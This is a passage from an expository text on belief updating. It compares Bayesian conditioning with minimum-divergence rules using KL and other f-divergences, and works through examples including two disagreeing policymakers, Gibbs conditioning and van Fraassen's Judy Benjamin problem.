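A Bayesian treats π and π' as rival hypotheses. After the panel's report, the Bayesian gives π some probability w and π' the rest, and so gives each state s the probability wπ(s) + (1 − w)π'(s). This mixture is usually not on the list, but the Bayesian can still accept the report, just as someone can be certain that a coin has a bias of either 20% or 80% and still give heads a probability of 50%. The literal reading of a list requires the receiver's own probabilities to equal one of the candidate distributions, which confuses believing that one of the candidates is correct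 with adopting one of them.

The weights depend on how plausible each candidate was beforehand and on how likely the panel was to issue its report if that candidate were true. Distance from the prior is relevant only if the prior itself is evidence about which candidate is true. As in the earlier case of the recorded die rolls, suppose the prior summarizes n past observations, in which state s occurred nμ(s) times. If the true distribution is q, the probability of that record is the product of q(s)^(nμ(s)) over the states. Its logarithm is

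n Σ μ(s) ln q(s) = −nD(μ||q) + n Σ μ(s) ln μ(s),

and the last term does not depend on q. The candidate with the smallest prior-weighted divergence is therefore the one that makes the record most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the words of *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), "likelihood maximization is the same as divergence minimization". *Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (2025) likewise describes minimizing the prior-weighted divergence over a convex set as a generalization of maximum likelihood.

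Suppose the policymaker's prior represents 100 observations, with counts of 40, 30 and 30. These counts are exp(100 × 0.000284), or about 1.03, times as probable under π' as under π. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two candidates would end up with 0.49 on π and 0.51 on π'. Averaging the candidates with these weights gives (0.318, 0.390, 0.292). The prior-weighted rule instead gives π' all the weight.

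The Bayesian would need about 10,350 observations in the same proportions to become 95% confident in π'. The rule selects the same candidate however large the record is, because D(μ||q) does not depend on n. Two people with the same prior therefore respond to the list in the same way, even if one guessed the prior and the other took it from a large registry of patients. That is hard to defend as a way of choosing between hypotheses, although it does less harm when the candidates are as similar as π and π'.

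The closest mixture is not a substitute for the Bayesian average either, although the two nearly coincide in this example. In the maximum-likelihood interpretation, the prior-weighted mixture describes a blended population, where each past observation came from either π or π', independently of the others. The blend that makes the record most probable is 48% π and 52% π', and a longer record with the same frequencies would leave these proportions unchanged. The Bayesian weights are the probabilities that each candidate alone produced all the observations, and they move toward 0 and 1 as the record grows.

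So a receiver who hears "these patients are a mixture of two types" can reasonably look for the closest mixture. But if the source means that one of two models is correct for every patient, the receiver should assign probabilities to the models and average over them. Allowing mixtures is then only a fallback for a receiver who cannot assign those probabilities even roughly, though it at least avoids the false certainty of picking one model.

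### When all f-divergences choose the same candidate

π and π' are so nearly the same distance from the prior that the choice of divergence determines which one ranks closer. Dominiak and colleagues give an exact condition under which the choice cannot affect the ranking. Suppose the prior and two candidates q1 and q2 give every state a positive probability. Then q1 is at least as close to the prior as q2 under every f-divergence if and only if some noisy reporting device leaves the prior unchanged and turns q2 into q1.

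When the true state is i, the device reports state j with probability K(i, j). For example, it might report the true state 90% of the time and otherwise report a state drawn from the prior μ. If the true state follows the prior, so do the device's reports. If the true state follows q2, the reports follow 0.9q2 + 0.1μ. Moving a candidate straight toward the prior therefore brings it closer to the prior under every f-divergence.

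One half of the proof uses the ratios of posterior to prior probabilities. When such a device exists,

q1(j)/μ(j) = Σ [μ(i)K(i, j)/μ(j)] × q2(i)/μ(i),

where the sum runs over the true states i. The weights in square brackets add up to 1 because the device leaves the prior unchanged. Each ratio for q1 is thus an average of the ratios for q2. An f-divergence is the average, under the prior, of a convex function of these ratios, and replacing numbers with averages of them cannot raise it. *Entropy, Divergence, and Majorization in Classical and Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) calls the general property monotonicity: passing two distributions through the same noisy process never increases the f-divergence between them. For the other half, Dominiak and colleagues show that if no such device exists, they can construct an f-divergence that ranks the candidates the other way.

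The ratios also provide a quick test. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if all f-divergences put q1 closer, its ratios must lie within the range of those for q2. In the panel example, the ratios are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.083 for π, and 0.8375, 1.35 and 0.867 for π'. Neither range contains the other, so some f-divergences must favor π and others π'. (Passing the test does not guarantee agreement, since a suitable device may still not exist.)

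Failing the test does not mean that the two directions of KL disagree. Dominiak and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the candidates (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where again neither range contains the other. But both directions of KL put the first candidate closer:

| Divergence from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
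| Prior-weighted KL | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Posterior-weighted KL | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Chi-squared | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| f-divergence with φ(x) = x³ − 1 | 0.408 | 0.312 |

The two candidates tie exactly under the chi-squared divergence, and only a measure that penalizes large increases more heavily, such as the one in the last row, favors the second. A receiver who has decided to use KL can ignore this disagreement between measures.

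Dominiak and colleagues also prove that any two f-divergences lead to different posteriors for some claim, unless one divergence is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This holds when both functions φ are twice differentiable and there are at least four states, or three with a non-uniform prior. Their proof shows that a list of two candidates is enough to produce the disagreement.

### Disagreement and trade from a common prior

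In the panel example, Dominiak and colleagues imagine two policymakers, Alice and Bob, who both start from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Alice uses the prior-weighted KL divergence and chooses π'. Bob uses the f-divergence with φ(x) = 1 − √x, which equals 1 − Σ √(μ(s)q(s)) and is symmetric in the two distributions. Bob's distances are 0.00593 for π and 0.00609 for π', so he chooses π. After hearing the same report, Alice lowers the probability of the third state from 30% to 26%, and Bob raises it to 32.5%. They would have agreed if the panel had given the probability of an event or a range for it.

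The disagreement gives them a reason to bet. Suppose each owns 5 units of a good in every state and values an amount x at √x. Both are then averse to risk, so before the report there is no bet that both would accept. After it, Alice gives the second state a probability of 40.5% and Bob gives it 37.5%. They can agree to a bet that gives Alice 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the others, leaving Bob with 4.70 and 5.19. Each expects to be slightly better off. Alice values the bet as much as an extra 0.006 units for certain, and Bob as much as an extra 0.003.

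Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that new information cannot lead to such trades between Bayesians who share a prior and have already made every exchange that benefits both. By Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, people with a common prior cannot knowingly hold different posteriors. Dominiak and colleagues conclude that neither result holds when the information is a general claim and the traders may use different f-divergences.

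Much of the disagreement between Alice and Bob in this example comes from forcing them to choose one of two candidates. If they can adopt mixtures, Alice gives π a weight of about 0.48 and Bob about 0.52. Their probabilities for the second state then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points instead of 3, and both slightly reduce the probability of the third state. Convex claims do not remove all disagreement, though, as the earlier die example showed.

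A Bayesian would also question whether Alice and Bob have a common prior. They agree about the three states, but the theorems require them to agree about the reporting process as well. Conditioning on the report would take Alice from μ to π' if the panel's chances of issuing it in the three states were in the proportions 0.84 to 1.35 to 0.87. For Bob, the proportions would have to be 0.75 to 1.25 to 1.08. Bob therefore behaves as if the report were 1.44 times as likely in the third state as in the first, while for Alice the factor is only 1.03. If they discussed how the panel works and agreed on one set of proportions, conditioning would give them the same posterior and they would have no reason to bet.

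## When the rule gives the same answer as Bayesian conditioning

Alice and Bob would have agreed if the panel had reported that an event occurred, because both would have conditioned on it. For the posterior-weighted KL divergence the proof is short. Suppose the source says that E occurred and μ(E) is positive. Every permitted posterior q gives all its probability to E, and each state s in E has the prior probability μ(s) = μ(E)μ(s|E). Substituting this into the divergence gives

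D(q||μ) = D(q||μ(·|E)) − ln μ(E).

The last term, −ln μ(E), depends only on how unlikely the event E is, so it is the same for every permitted q. *The concentration game* (2026) calls it the "event cost". The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q is the conditional distribution μ(·|E), so minimizing the divergence gives the same answer as conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule follows from the earlier split of the divergence into a part between the cells of a partition and a part within them. The source has fixed each cell's total probability, so the receiver can reduce only the part within cells. That part is zero exactly when every cell with positive probability keeps the prior's proportions. An event claim is the special case where one cell gets probability 1.

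The same split explains why the prior-weighted rule agrees with conditioning in the limit as the claimed probability of improvement approaches 1, even though the divergence becomes infinite. The smallest prior-weighted divergence is 1.61 when the claimed probability is 0.99 and 6.21 when it is 0.999999. This growth comes entirely from the part between cells, which is the same for all permitted posteriors and so does not affect how the receiver divides the probability of improvement.

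### Bayes' rule for data

Statisticians usually learn about one thing, such as a patient's prospects, by observing another, such as a test result. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, distinguish Bayes' theorem from Bayes' rule. Bayes' theorem is an identity about the receiver's old beliefs that relates the probability of a hypothesis given some data to the probability of the data given the hypothesis. It holds whether or not anyone collects the data. Bayes' rule is the further assumption that, once the data arrive, the receiver's new probability for the hypothesis should equal the old probability conditional on those data. Caticha and Giffin derive this assumption from the posterior-weighted rule by minimizing over joint distributions of hypotheses and data.

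For the patient who knows that the source would report "80%" with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 in the three states, the joint distribution is:

| | None | Partial | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source reports "80%" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Source reports something else | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Seeing the report sets the top row's total probability to 1. By the event proof, the closest joint distribution keeps the proportions within that row, so the posterior is (0.217, 0.391, 0.391), the same as under Bayes' rule.

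If the patient half remembers the report and is 70% sure it said "80%", the row totals become 0.7 and 0.3. The rule then averages the two rows' posteriors with those weights, which gives about (0.374, 0.341, 0.285). Caticha and Giffin point out that this is Jeffrey's rule again.

The receiver can also apply observations in any order and reach the same result, which was not true of the two rain forecasts. Giffin and Caticha explain that two experiments produce two separate variables, and that the result of one cannot undo the result of the other. Each constraint therefore still holds after the receiver applies the next.

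The derivation is less secure for continuous data. Any exact measurement, such as a blood pressure of precisely 120, has prior probability zero, so every permitted joint distribution has infinite KL divergence from the prior. Conditioning can also be ambiguous here, because the probabilities given an event of probability zero can depend on which sequence of positive-probability events the receiver uses to approximate it (the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox). *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of minimizing KL divergence only where conditioning is unambiguous, and elsewhere defines the posterior as a limit.

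### A penalty instead of a constraint

Once the observed data x are fixed, the only thing left to choose in the joint distribution is q, the distribution over hypotheses. Write f(x|s) for the probability of the data if s is true. The joint divergence is then

Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / (μ(s)f(x|s)) ) = D(q||μ) − Σ q(s) ln f(x|s).

So the receiver can ignore joint distributions and minimize the right-hand side over q without constraints. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, describes the result as a balance between the prior and the evidence. Minimizing only the divergence would leave the receiver at the prior, while minimizing only the other term would put all the probability on the state that makes the data most likely, which here is complete improvement.

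| Posterior | Divergence from prior | Average of −ln f | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Bayesian, (0.217, 0.391, 0.391) | 0.186 | 0.591 | 0.777 |
| Certainty of complete improvement | 1.609 | 0.105 | 1.715 |

The smallest possible sum, 0.777, is −ln 0.46, the event cost of the report.

The economist Arnold Zellner derived essentially this expression in 1988 by treating updating as information processing. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) reports an objection from the statistician José Bernardo that the information in log-probabilities might not be compatible with that in log-likelihoods. The joint derivation seems to answer this objection for discrete data, since both terms come from a single divergence.

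Bissiri and colleagues extend the expression to people who cannot say how probable the data would be under each hypothesis. Such a person replaces −ln f(x|s) with a loss l(s, x), which measures how badly s fits x. For a median, the loss could be the distance between the proposed median and the observation. The minimizer is proportional to μ(s) exp(−l(s, x)), and it equals the Bayesian posterior when the loss is −ln f. Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, apply the idea to information received by word of mouth. If an expert says that a quantity θ is close to zero, the receiver can use the loss wθ², where the weight w is a matter of judgment.

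This differs from the minimum-divergence rule, even though the same divergence appears in both. The rule imposes a constraint that the posterior must satisfy whatever the prior was. A loss is a penalty that the receiver weighs against the distance from the prior, and a strong enough prior can outweigh it. A penalty of ln 4 on "no improvement" takes the medical prior to (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), the same result as the 80% claim. But a receiver who already gave improvement a probability of 80% would stay there under the constraint and move to 94% under the penalty. Repeating the message would have no effect under the constraint but would count as new evidence under the penalty.

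The two directions of the KL divergence agree when the observation enters as a constraint, but not when the divergence is a penalty added to the loss −ln f. In that case, replacing D(q||μ) with the prior-weighted divergence gives about (0.251, 0.337, 0.412), which is not the Bayesian posterior. Bissiri and Walker prove that, among the f-divergences, only the posterior-weighted KL divergence (up to a constant factor) always gives the same result whether the receiver processes several pieces of information together or one at a time. Suppose a second, independent source issues the same report with the same probabilities. Under a chi-squared penalty, the receiver ends at about (0.199, 0.418, 0.383) after taking the reports in turn, but at (0.185, 0.440, 0.375) after taking them together. The posterior-weighted KL penalty gives (0.069, 0.372, 0.559) both ways. This is a good argument for using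 the posterior-weighted divergence as a penalty, but it doesn't carry over to constraints, where a later claim can legitimately replace an earlier one.

### Conditioning on a large sample

These derivations all obtain conditioning from minimum divergence. The Gibbs conditioning principle does the reverse, and it covers claims that are not events in the original description of the states. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, sets out a version that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 1985. A receiver who thinks a die is fair learns that its average roll is 5. That statement corresponds to a set of long sequences of rolls rather than a set of faces. The receiver therefore treats all sequences of n rolls as equally likely, keeps those with an average of 5, and calculates the probability of each face for one roll in such a sequence.

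With two rolls, the surviving sequences are (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4), so the first roll is equally likely to be a 4, a 5 or a 6. Longer sequences give a less crude answer:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rolls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Four rolls | 0 | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Ten rolls | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
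| Limit, and posterior-weighted rule | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Prior-weighted rule | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |

The limit is the posterior-weighted answer because, as the earlier factorial calculation showed, the probability that n draws from μ have frequencies q is roughly exp(−nD(q||μ)). After 1,000 draws, permitted frequencies whose divergence is 0.01 above the minimum are about 22,000 times less probable than the closest ones. The number of possible frequency distributions grows much more slowly than these ratios, so almost all the surviving sequences have frequencies near the closest member of the claim set. *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* adds that any fixed number of draws from the sample behave, in the limit, like independent draws from that member.

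The theorem in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* requires a form of convexity, and it requires distributions in the interior of the claim set to come as close to the prior as those on its boundary. The claim that an average is exactly 5 gives a set with no interior, so Yu conditions on averages within a small margin of 5 and then shrinks the margin. Convexity matters because, if two distributions in the set were equally close to the prior, the sequences that survive conditioning would fall into two groups. If the source says that the chance of improvement is either at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and the prior is 0.5, half the surviving probability goes to each group and a randomly chosen patient still has a 50% chance of improving. Conditioning on the sample therefore doesn't support using a tie-breaking rule to pick one of the two distributions.

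For some claims, the two rules agree exactly without the sample size going to infinity. *The concentration game* notes that if every draw has to fall in E, each draw follows the conditional distribution at any sample size. The 80% claim also gives exact agreement at any sample size where exactly 80% is possible. If exactly eight of ten patients improve, each has an 80% chance of being one of them, and the ratio of partial to complete improvement is still three to two.

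This agreement requires the claim to describe the frequencies in a large sample of independent draws from μ, and the receiver to remain certain that the draws came from μ. A fair die averages 5 or more over 1,000 rolls with a probability below one in 10^184. Most people who heard of such an average would conclude that the die was loaded, but Skyrms's receiver accepts that a fair die produced it. The figure of 0.478 is therefore the receiver's probability that a roll taken from this batch was a 6, while the receiver's probability of a 6 on the next roll after the batch is still 1/6.

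A source who says "this die averages 5" usually means the claim to apply to the next roll too. To learn about that roll from the claim, the receiver needs a prior over the die's possible biases. Yu mentions one alternative, a prior that treats all distributions over the faces as equally likely. A simpler example is a spinner with outcomes 1, 2 and 3 and a claimed average of 2.5. Conditioning a uniform prior over biases on that average gives probabilities of (0.125, 0.25, 0.625) for the next spin, while the posterior-weighted rule gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). The results are close, but the claim counts as information about the spinner only in the Bayesian calculation.

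Yu replies to critics of Skyrms, chiefly Teddy Seidenfeld, that no way of enlarging the state space is neutral, because each commits the receiver to some prior over future evidence. That is true, but some choices still suit a given report better than others. Sequences of rolls from a known fair die are suitable when the report is about an unusual batch of rolls, and a space of possible biases is suitable when it is about the die itself.

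Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, uses the same theorem without a real sample. A decision maker becomes convinced that the right distribution lies in a closed convex set, such as the set of all mixtures of several experts' opinions. The decision maker then imagines a huge sample from the original prior and conditions on its frequencies falling in that set. The sample is only a mathematical device, so it can be as large as necessary without any new data. Bickel presents this as a way to secure Bayesian coherence for the posterior-weighted rule. The answer is then a limit of conditional probabilities, but these condition on an event in an imaginary sample rather than on what the experts reported.

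### Is conditioning a special case?

Williams, in 1980, and later Caticha and Giffin took the equivalence proofs to show that conditioning is one application of a more general method. On this view, Bayesians and people who minimize divergence follow the same principle: they change only the beliefs that new information requires them to change. An observation fixes the probabilities of the data and leaves the probabilities conditional on the data unchanged. The same method handles a claim about an average, which fixes an expected value instead. Giffin and Caticha conclude that the method can reproduce every aspect of orthodox Bayesian inference and also solve problems that Bayes' rule cannot, such as combining data with an expected value that the posterior must match.

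The proofs show that the posterior-weighted rule never conflicts with conditioning on an event in the space where the receiver applies the rule. Every f-divergence also has this property, so the proofs don't establish that the rule is right for other claims. For example, when the claim is that a die's average is 5, one direction of KL gives a 6 a probability of 48% and the other gives 57%. Bickel, citing Diaconis and Zabell, makes the same point about derivations of conditioning from minimum relative entropy.

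Caticha and Giffin support the rule with more than its agreement with Bayesian conditioning. They use axioms to narrow the choice to a one-parameter family, and argue that the parameter must be the same for all systems. They then set its value by appealing to statistical mechanics, which uses the posterior-weighted rule with a uniform prior and has an outstanding record for systems in thermal equilibrium. These systems contain enormous numbers of particles and have a known average energy, so the Gibbs conditioning principle already explains why the rule works for them. The rule's success there is much weaker evidence about how a patient should respond to a single report.

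*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) disputes even the claim that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of minimizing the divergence. Its reason is that extending Jeffrey's rule to evidence that only sets lower bounds on probabilities gives results that do not always minimize the divergence. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol are equally likely to be guilty, and a reliable but smudged note is equally likely to read "Ann or Beth" or "Beth or Carol". The extended rule assigns half the probability to each reading and divides it between the two suspects in proportion to their prior probabilities, so Beth gets 50% and Ann and Carol get 25% each. But if the receiver records only that each pair has a probability of at least 50%, the prior already meets that condition, so minimizing the divergence changes nothing.

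Beth should become the leading suspect, so the minimum-divergence answer is wrong here. The error seems to come from translating the evidence into bounds, which left out part of what the receiver knew. If the states include the note's wording (it might also have read "Ann or Carol"), the claim gives a probability for each wording, and the posterior-weighted rule also gives Beth 50%.

### From the reporting process to a claim set, and back

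Dominiak and colleagues prove two results about how much the framework and Bayesian conditioning have in common. One starts with a known reporting process and constructs a claim set for which minimum divergence gives the Bayesian posterior. Let r(s) be the probability of the message m in state s, divided by its overall probability. The Bayesian posterior is then μ(s)r(s). For an f-divergence with the function φ, whose slope is φ′, the claim set contains every q that satisfies

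Σ φ′(r(s)) q(s) = Σ φ′(r(s)) μ(s)r(s).

The Bayesian posterior clearly satisfies this linear condition. It is also the closest distribution that does, because the slope of the divergence there is φ′(r(s)), the same quantity whose average the condition fixes, as the method of Lagrange multipliers requires. (The proof assumes that the message is possible in every state or that φ has a finite slope at zero.)

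In the medical example, the posterior-weighted version of the condition requires the average of ln P(m|s) to be −0.591, and the prior-weighted version requires the average of 1/P(m|s) to be 2.17. No source would state either condition, and the receiver has to know the likelihoods to write them down. Anyone who knows the likelihoods can use Bayes' rule directly. The result shows that the framework includes ordinary Bayesian updating, but it doesn't help with a claim whose reporting process is unknown.

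The other result is the theorem mentioned at the start, that almost any updating rule is Bayesian for some reporting process. Such a process exists whenever the prior is a weighted average, with all weights positive, of the posteriors that the possible messages produce. The weight λ(m) is then the overall probability of message m, and the probability of m in state s is λ(m) times the ratio of posterior to prior in that state.

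Suppose the source can say only "80%" or "20%" about the chance of improvement. The minimum-divergence rule gives (0.2, 0.48, 0.32) after "80%" and (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) after "20%", and the prior is halfway between them. The receiver therefore behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the source says "80%" with probability 0.8 if the patient will improve, whether partially or completely, and with probability 0.2 otherwise.

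A receiver who moves in the opposite direction from the source's claim can also be modeled as a Bayesian. Someone who moves to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) on hearing "80%" and to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) on hearing "20%" lowers the chance of improvement when the source calls it high. The prior is again halfway between the two posteriors, so this person updates as if the source were more likely to say "80%" when the patient will not improve.

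Dominiak and colleagues prove that such weights exist for any finite list of possible messages that includes every event claim, provided that learning an event never lowers the probability of any state inside it and always lowers the probability of every state outside it. If no such weights existed, there would be a bet, with payoffs that differ between states, whose expected value no message could raise. But learning that one of the best-paying states is true raises the bet's expected value, because it moves probability toward those states and away from the rest. So the weights exist. The responses to all other claims can be anything. If the list leaves out event claims, the weights may not exist, which matters for whether a rule is coherent across the claims a receiver might hear.

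The theorem shows that a Bayesian could follow the minimum-divergence rule, but it shows the same for the perverse receiver's rule. Choosing between them requires judging which reporting process is believable. For the patient, the minimum-divergence rule agrees with Bayesian conditioning only if the source is exactly as likely to say "80%" before a partial recovery as before a complete one. That is plausible if the source counts both simply as improvement, but doubtful if it tends to give higher figures to patients who will recover completely.

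## Claims about a conditional probability: the Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known test case for the minimum-divergence rule is a claim about a conditional probability. Van Fraassen introduced it in 1981 with a story borrowed from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol, soldiers of the Blue Army, get lost during war games. The terrain is divided into Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but says that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters Company area. The radio then goes dead. The problem is to determine what probability Judy should now give to being in Blue territory.

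Most people say 1/2, as before, because the officer seems to have spoken only about where Judy would be if she were in Red territory. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern 2013, first published in 1997) reports that van Fraassen asked many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer. Of the two rules, only the prior-weighted one gives 1/2.

### Why the posterior-weighted rule favors Blue territory

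The claim does not distinguish between the two Blue areas, so three states are enough: Red Second Company, Red Headquarters and Blue, with the prior (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Let v be the claimed probability of the headquarters area given Red territory, and r the posterior probability of Red territory. Every permitted posterior then has the form ((1 − v)r, vr, 1 − r), and Judy only has to choose r. Splitting the divergence into a part between the territories and a part within them gives

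D(q||μ) = r ln(r/0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.5) + rK,

where K = v ln(v/0.5) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/0.5). K measures how far the claimed split of Red territory is from the even split in the prior.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives (1 − r)/r = e^K. For v = 3/4, K is about 0.131, so the odds of Blue to Red become 1.14 to 1. The posterior is van Fraassen's answer, (0.117, 0.351, 0.532), and the probability of Blue rises from 50% to about 53%.

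The probability of Blue rises because of the term rK. The officer's claim forces Judy to give up the even split of Red territory, which adds rK to the divergence. Since r is the posterior probability of Red, she can reduce this term by making Red less likely. K is positive for every v except 1/2, so any other figure from the officer makes Blue more likely. For v = 7/8, the probability of Blue rises to 58%. As v approaches 1, K approaches ln 2, the odds of Blue to Red approach 2 to 1, and the probability of Blue approaches 2/3.

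Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seems to "indulge in wishful thinking", since she becomes more confident of being on friendly ground as the threat of the enemy's headquarters grows. But the formula treats the two Red areas alike, so a claim of 1/4 would raise the probability of Blue as much as a claim of 3/4. Grove and Halpern find this even stranger, because if Judy knew in advance that the officer would give a figure other than 1/2, she could apparently raise her probability of Blue before hearing it.

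### Why the prior-weighted rule leaves Blue territory alone

The prior-weighted divergence splits in the same way:

D(μ||q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/r) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(1 − r)) + 0.5L,

where L = 0.5 ln(0.5/v) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(1 − v)). The weight on L is the prior probability of Red, which Judy cannot change by choosing r. So only the first two terms matter, and their sum is smallest at r = 1/2. Dividing this between the two Red areas in the claimed proportions gives (1/8, 3/8, 1/2).

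The prior-weighted rule leaves the probability of A unchanged for any prior that gives all three states a positive probability, as long as the claim fixes the probability of B given A at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

### Williams's continuity argument

A footnote added to van Fraassen's paper just before printing gives an answer to the paper's puzzle. P. M. Williams, whose 1980 work had presented conditioning as a special case of the posterior-weighted rule, pointed out in correspondence that at v = 1 the officer would be telling Judy that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this event gives (0, 1/3, 2/3). If the posterior should change smoothly with the claimed value, the probability of Blue must already be close to 2/3 when v is close to 1, so it cannot stay at 1/2 for every v below 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the start of the justification that the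 posterior-weighted rule needed.

Eva and colleagues give formulas for updating on a claim like the officer's by minimizing any of several f-divergences. The table shows the resulting values of Judy's probability of Blue. The Hellinger distance is the square-root measure that Bob used in the example of the two policymakers.

| Claimed probability v | Posterior-weighted KL | Prior-weighted KL | Hellinger | Chi-squared |
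|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.556 |
| 0.875 | 0.578 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.610 |
| 0.99 | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.662 |
| 1 (conditioning) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The argument counts against the prior-weighted rule. Its divergence is infinite at v = 1, and the earlier remedy of taking a limit gives (0, 1/2, 1/2) instead of the Bayesian answer. The modified divergence of Dominiak and colleagues does give 2/3 at v = 1, but the update is discontinuous there. Judy would stay at 1/2 if the officer said 99.9999% and move to 2/3 if he said 100%.

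Eva and colleagues defend treating a claim of certainty differently from a weaker claim, because certainty rules out one of the ways of being in Red territory, whereas any weaker claim only redistributes probability among them. That logical difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much to a soldier for whom a one-in-a-million chance is practically the same as zero.

The Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence also satisfy continuity but give different answers at 3/4, so continuity does not single out the posterior-weighted rule. Van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman made a similar point in 1986, using two other measures that agree with Jeffrey's rule but not with each other on the Judy Benjamin problem. Continuity alone does not even require Blue's probability to rise at 3/4, since that probability could fall before rising to 2/3.

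### Keeping Red fixed and using Jeffrey's rule

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the answer of 1/2 and argue that Jeffrey's rule produces it. This was unexpected, because philosophers had taken the case to show that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule were not enough. Jeffrey's rule requires a probability for each cell of a partition, and the officer's message does not supply them all. Douven and Romeijn supply the missing number by keeping the probability of Red at 1/2, on the ground that Judy has received no information that seems relevant to it. The three cells then have probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, and Jeffrey's rule determines her other probabilities from these.

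Douven and Romeijn also describe the update as Adams conditioning, a rule that Richard Bradley proposed in 2005. It changes the probabilities conditional on A but keeps the probability of A, so it amounts to Jeffrey's rule with one cell held constant. They note that minimizing the prior-weighted divergence gives the same result.

Critics have objected that this assumes what it should prove. Douven and Romeijn reply that stating an intuition is not an argument and so cannot beg the question. In a more substantial reply to Williams, they deny that learning "if A, then B" always amounts to conditioning on the falsity of "A and not B", citing the example of Sarah's drinks at the hotel. But Eva and colleagues answer that Sarah also learns of an obstacle unrelated to the weather, and their answer applies here too. Judy would need a similar reason to think that whatever explains the officer's message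 is unrelated to which territory she is in.

Douven and Romeijn recommend keeping the probability of A fixed only in some cases. In another of their examples, someone has shot a jeweller and someone has stolen a watch from the shop, and it is unclear whether the same person did both. Kate thinks that Henry may be the thief but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate should become less confident that Henry is the thief and keep the same doubt that he is the shooter.

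To cover cases in between, Douven and Romeijn propose a Hellinger distance with a weight on each state. The more reluctant the receiver is to change a state's probability, the larger its weight. Suppose the prior gives 0.1 to Henry being both the robber and the shooter, 0.7 to his being only the robber, 0.1 to his being only the shooter and 0.1 to his being neither. The claim is that if he was the robber, the odds are 3 to 1 that he was also the shooter. With equal weights, the probability that he was the robber falls from 80% to about 71%. If the states in which he was the shooter have 100 times the weight of the others, it falls to about 13%. Douven and Romeijn admit that choosing the weights may be an art, with no further rule to guide it. The receiver must therefore judge how the claim bears on the case before choosing the weights.

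McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, raises a sharper objection to the general answer of 1/2. An officer who has ruled out only the Red Second Company area could say, "If you are in Red territory, you are certainly in the headquarters area." Keeping the probability of Red fixed leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. But the officer could equally say, "If you are not in the Red headquarters area, you are certainly not in the Red Second Company area." Keeping the probability of not being in the Red headquarters area fixed at 3/4 raises the probability of Blue to 3/4. Officers who follow these two conventions would send their messages in exactly the same circumstances, so Judy should respond to both messages in the same way.

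The prior-weighted rule has the same difficulty with claims just short of certainty. If the officer says "almost certainly" in both messages, this rule gives Blue a probability of 1/2 after one message and about 3/4 after the other. The posterior-weighted rule gives about 2/3 after either message.

### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

Grove and Halpern reach 1/2 without any divergence. On their reading, the officer's message is not an instruction to Judy about what to believe. It is a true statement about what headquarters believes, so Judy can condition on it once she has a prior over the beliefs that headquarters might hold. They make five assumptions:

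- Headquarters' beliefs are a distribution over the four areas.
- Before the message, Judy's prior is uniform over all such distributions, described by the probabilities they give to three of the areas.
- Headquarters always reports its probability of the headquarters area given Red territory, accurately, and never sends any other kind of message.
- The announced figure v means that this probability lies within some small margin of v.
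- Judy trusts headquarters. Her probability for each area is the average of the probabilities that headquarters might give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

Under these assumptions, the chance that headquarters gives Blue a probability below p is p²(3 − 2p), and the chance that its conditional probability is below v is v. The chance that both are true is the product, v × p²(3 − 2p), so the two quantities are independent. Judy therefore learns nothing from v about how likely headquarters thinks Blue is, and her own probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for every v.

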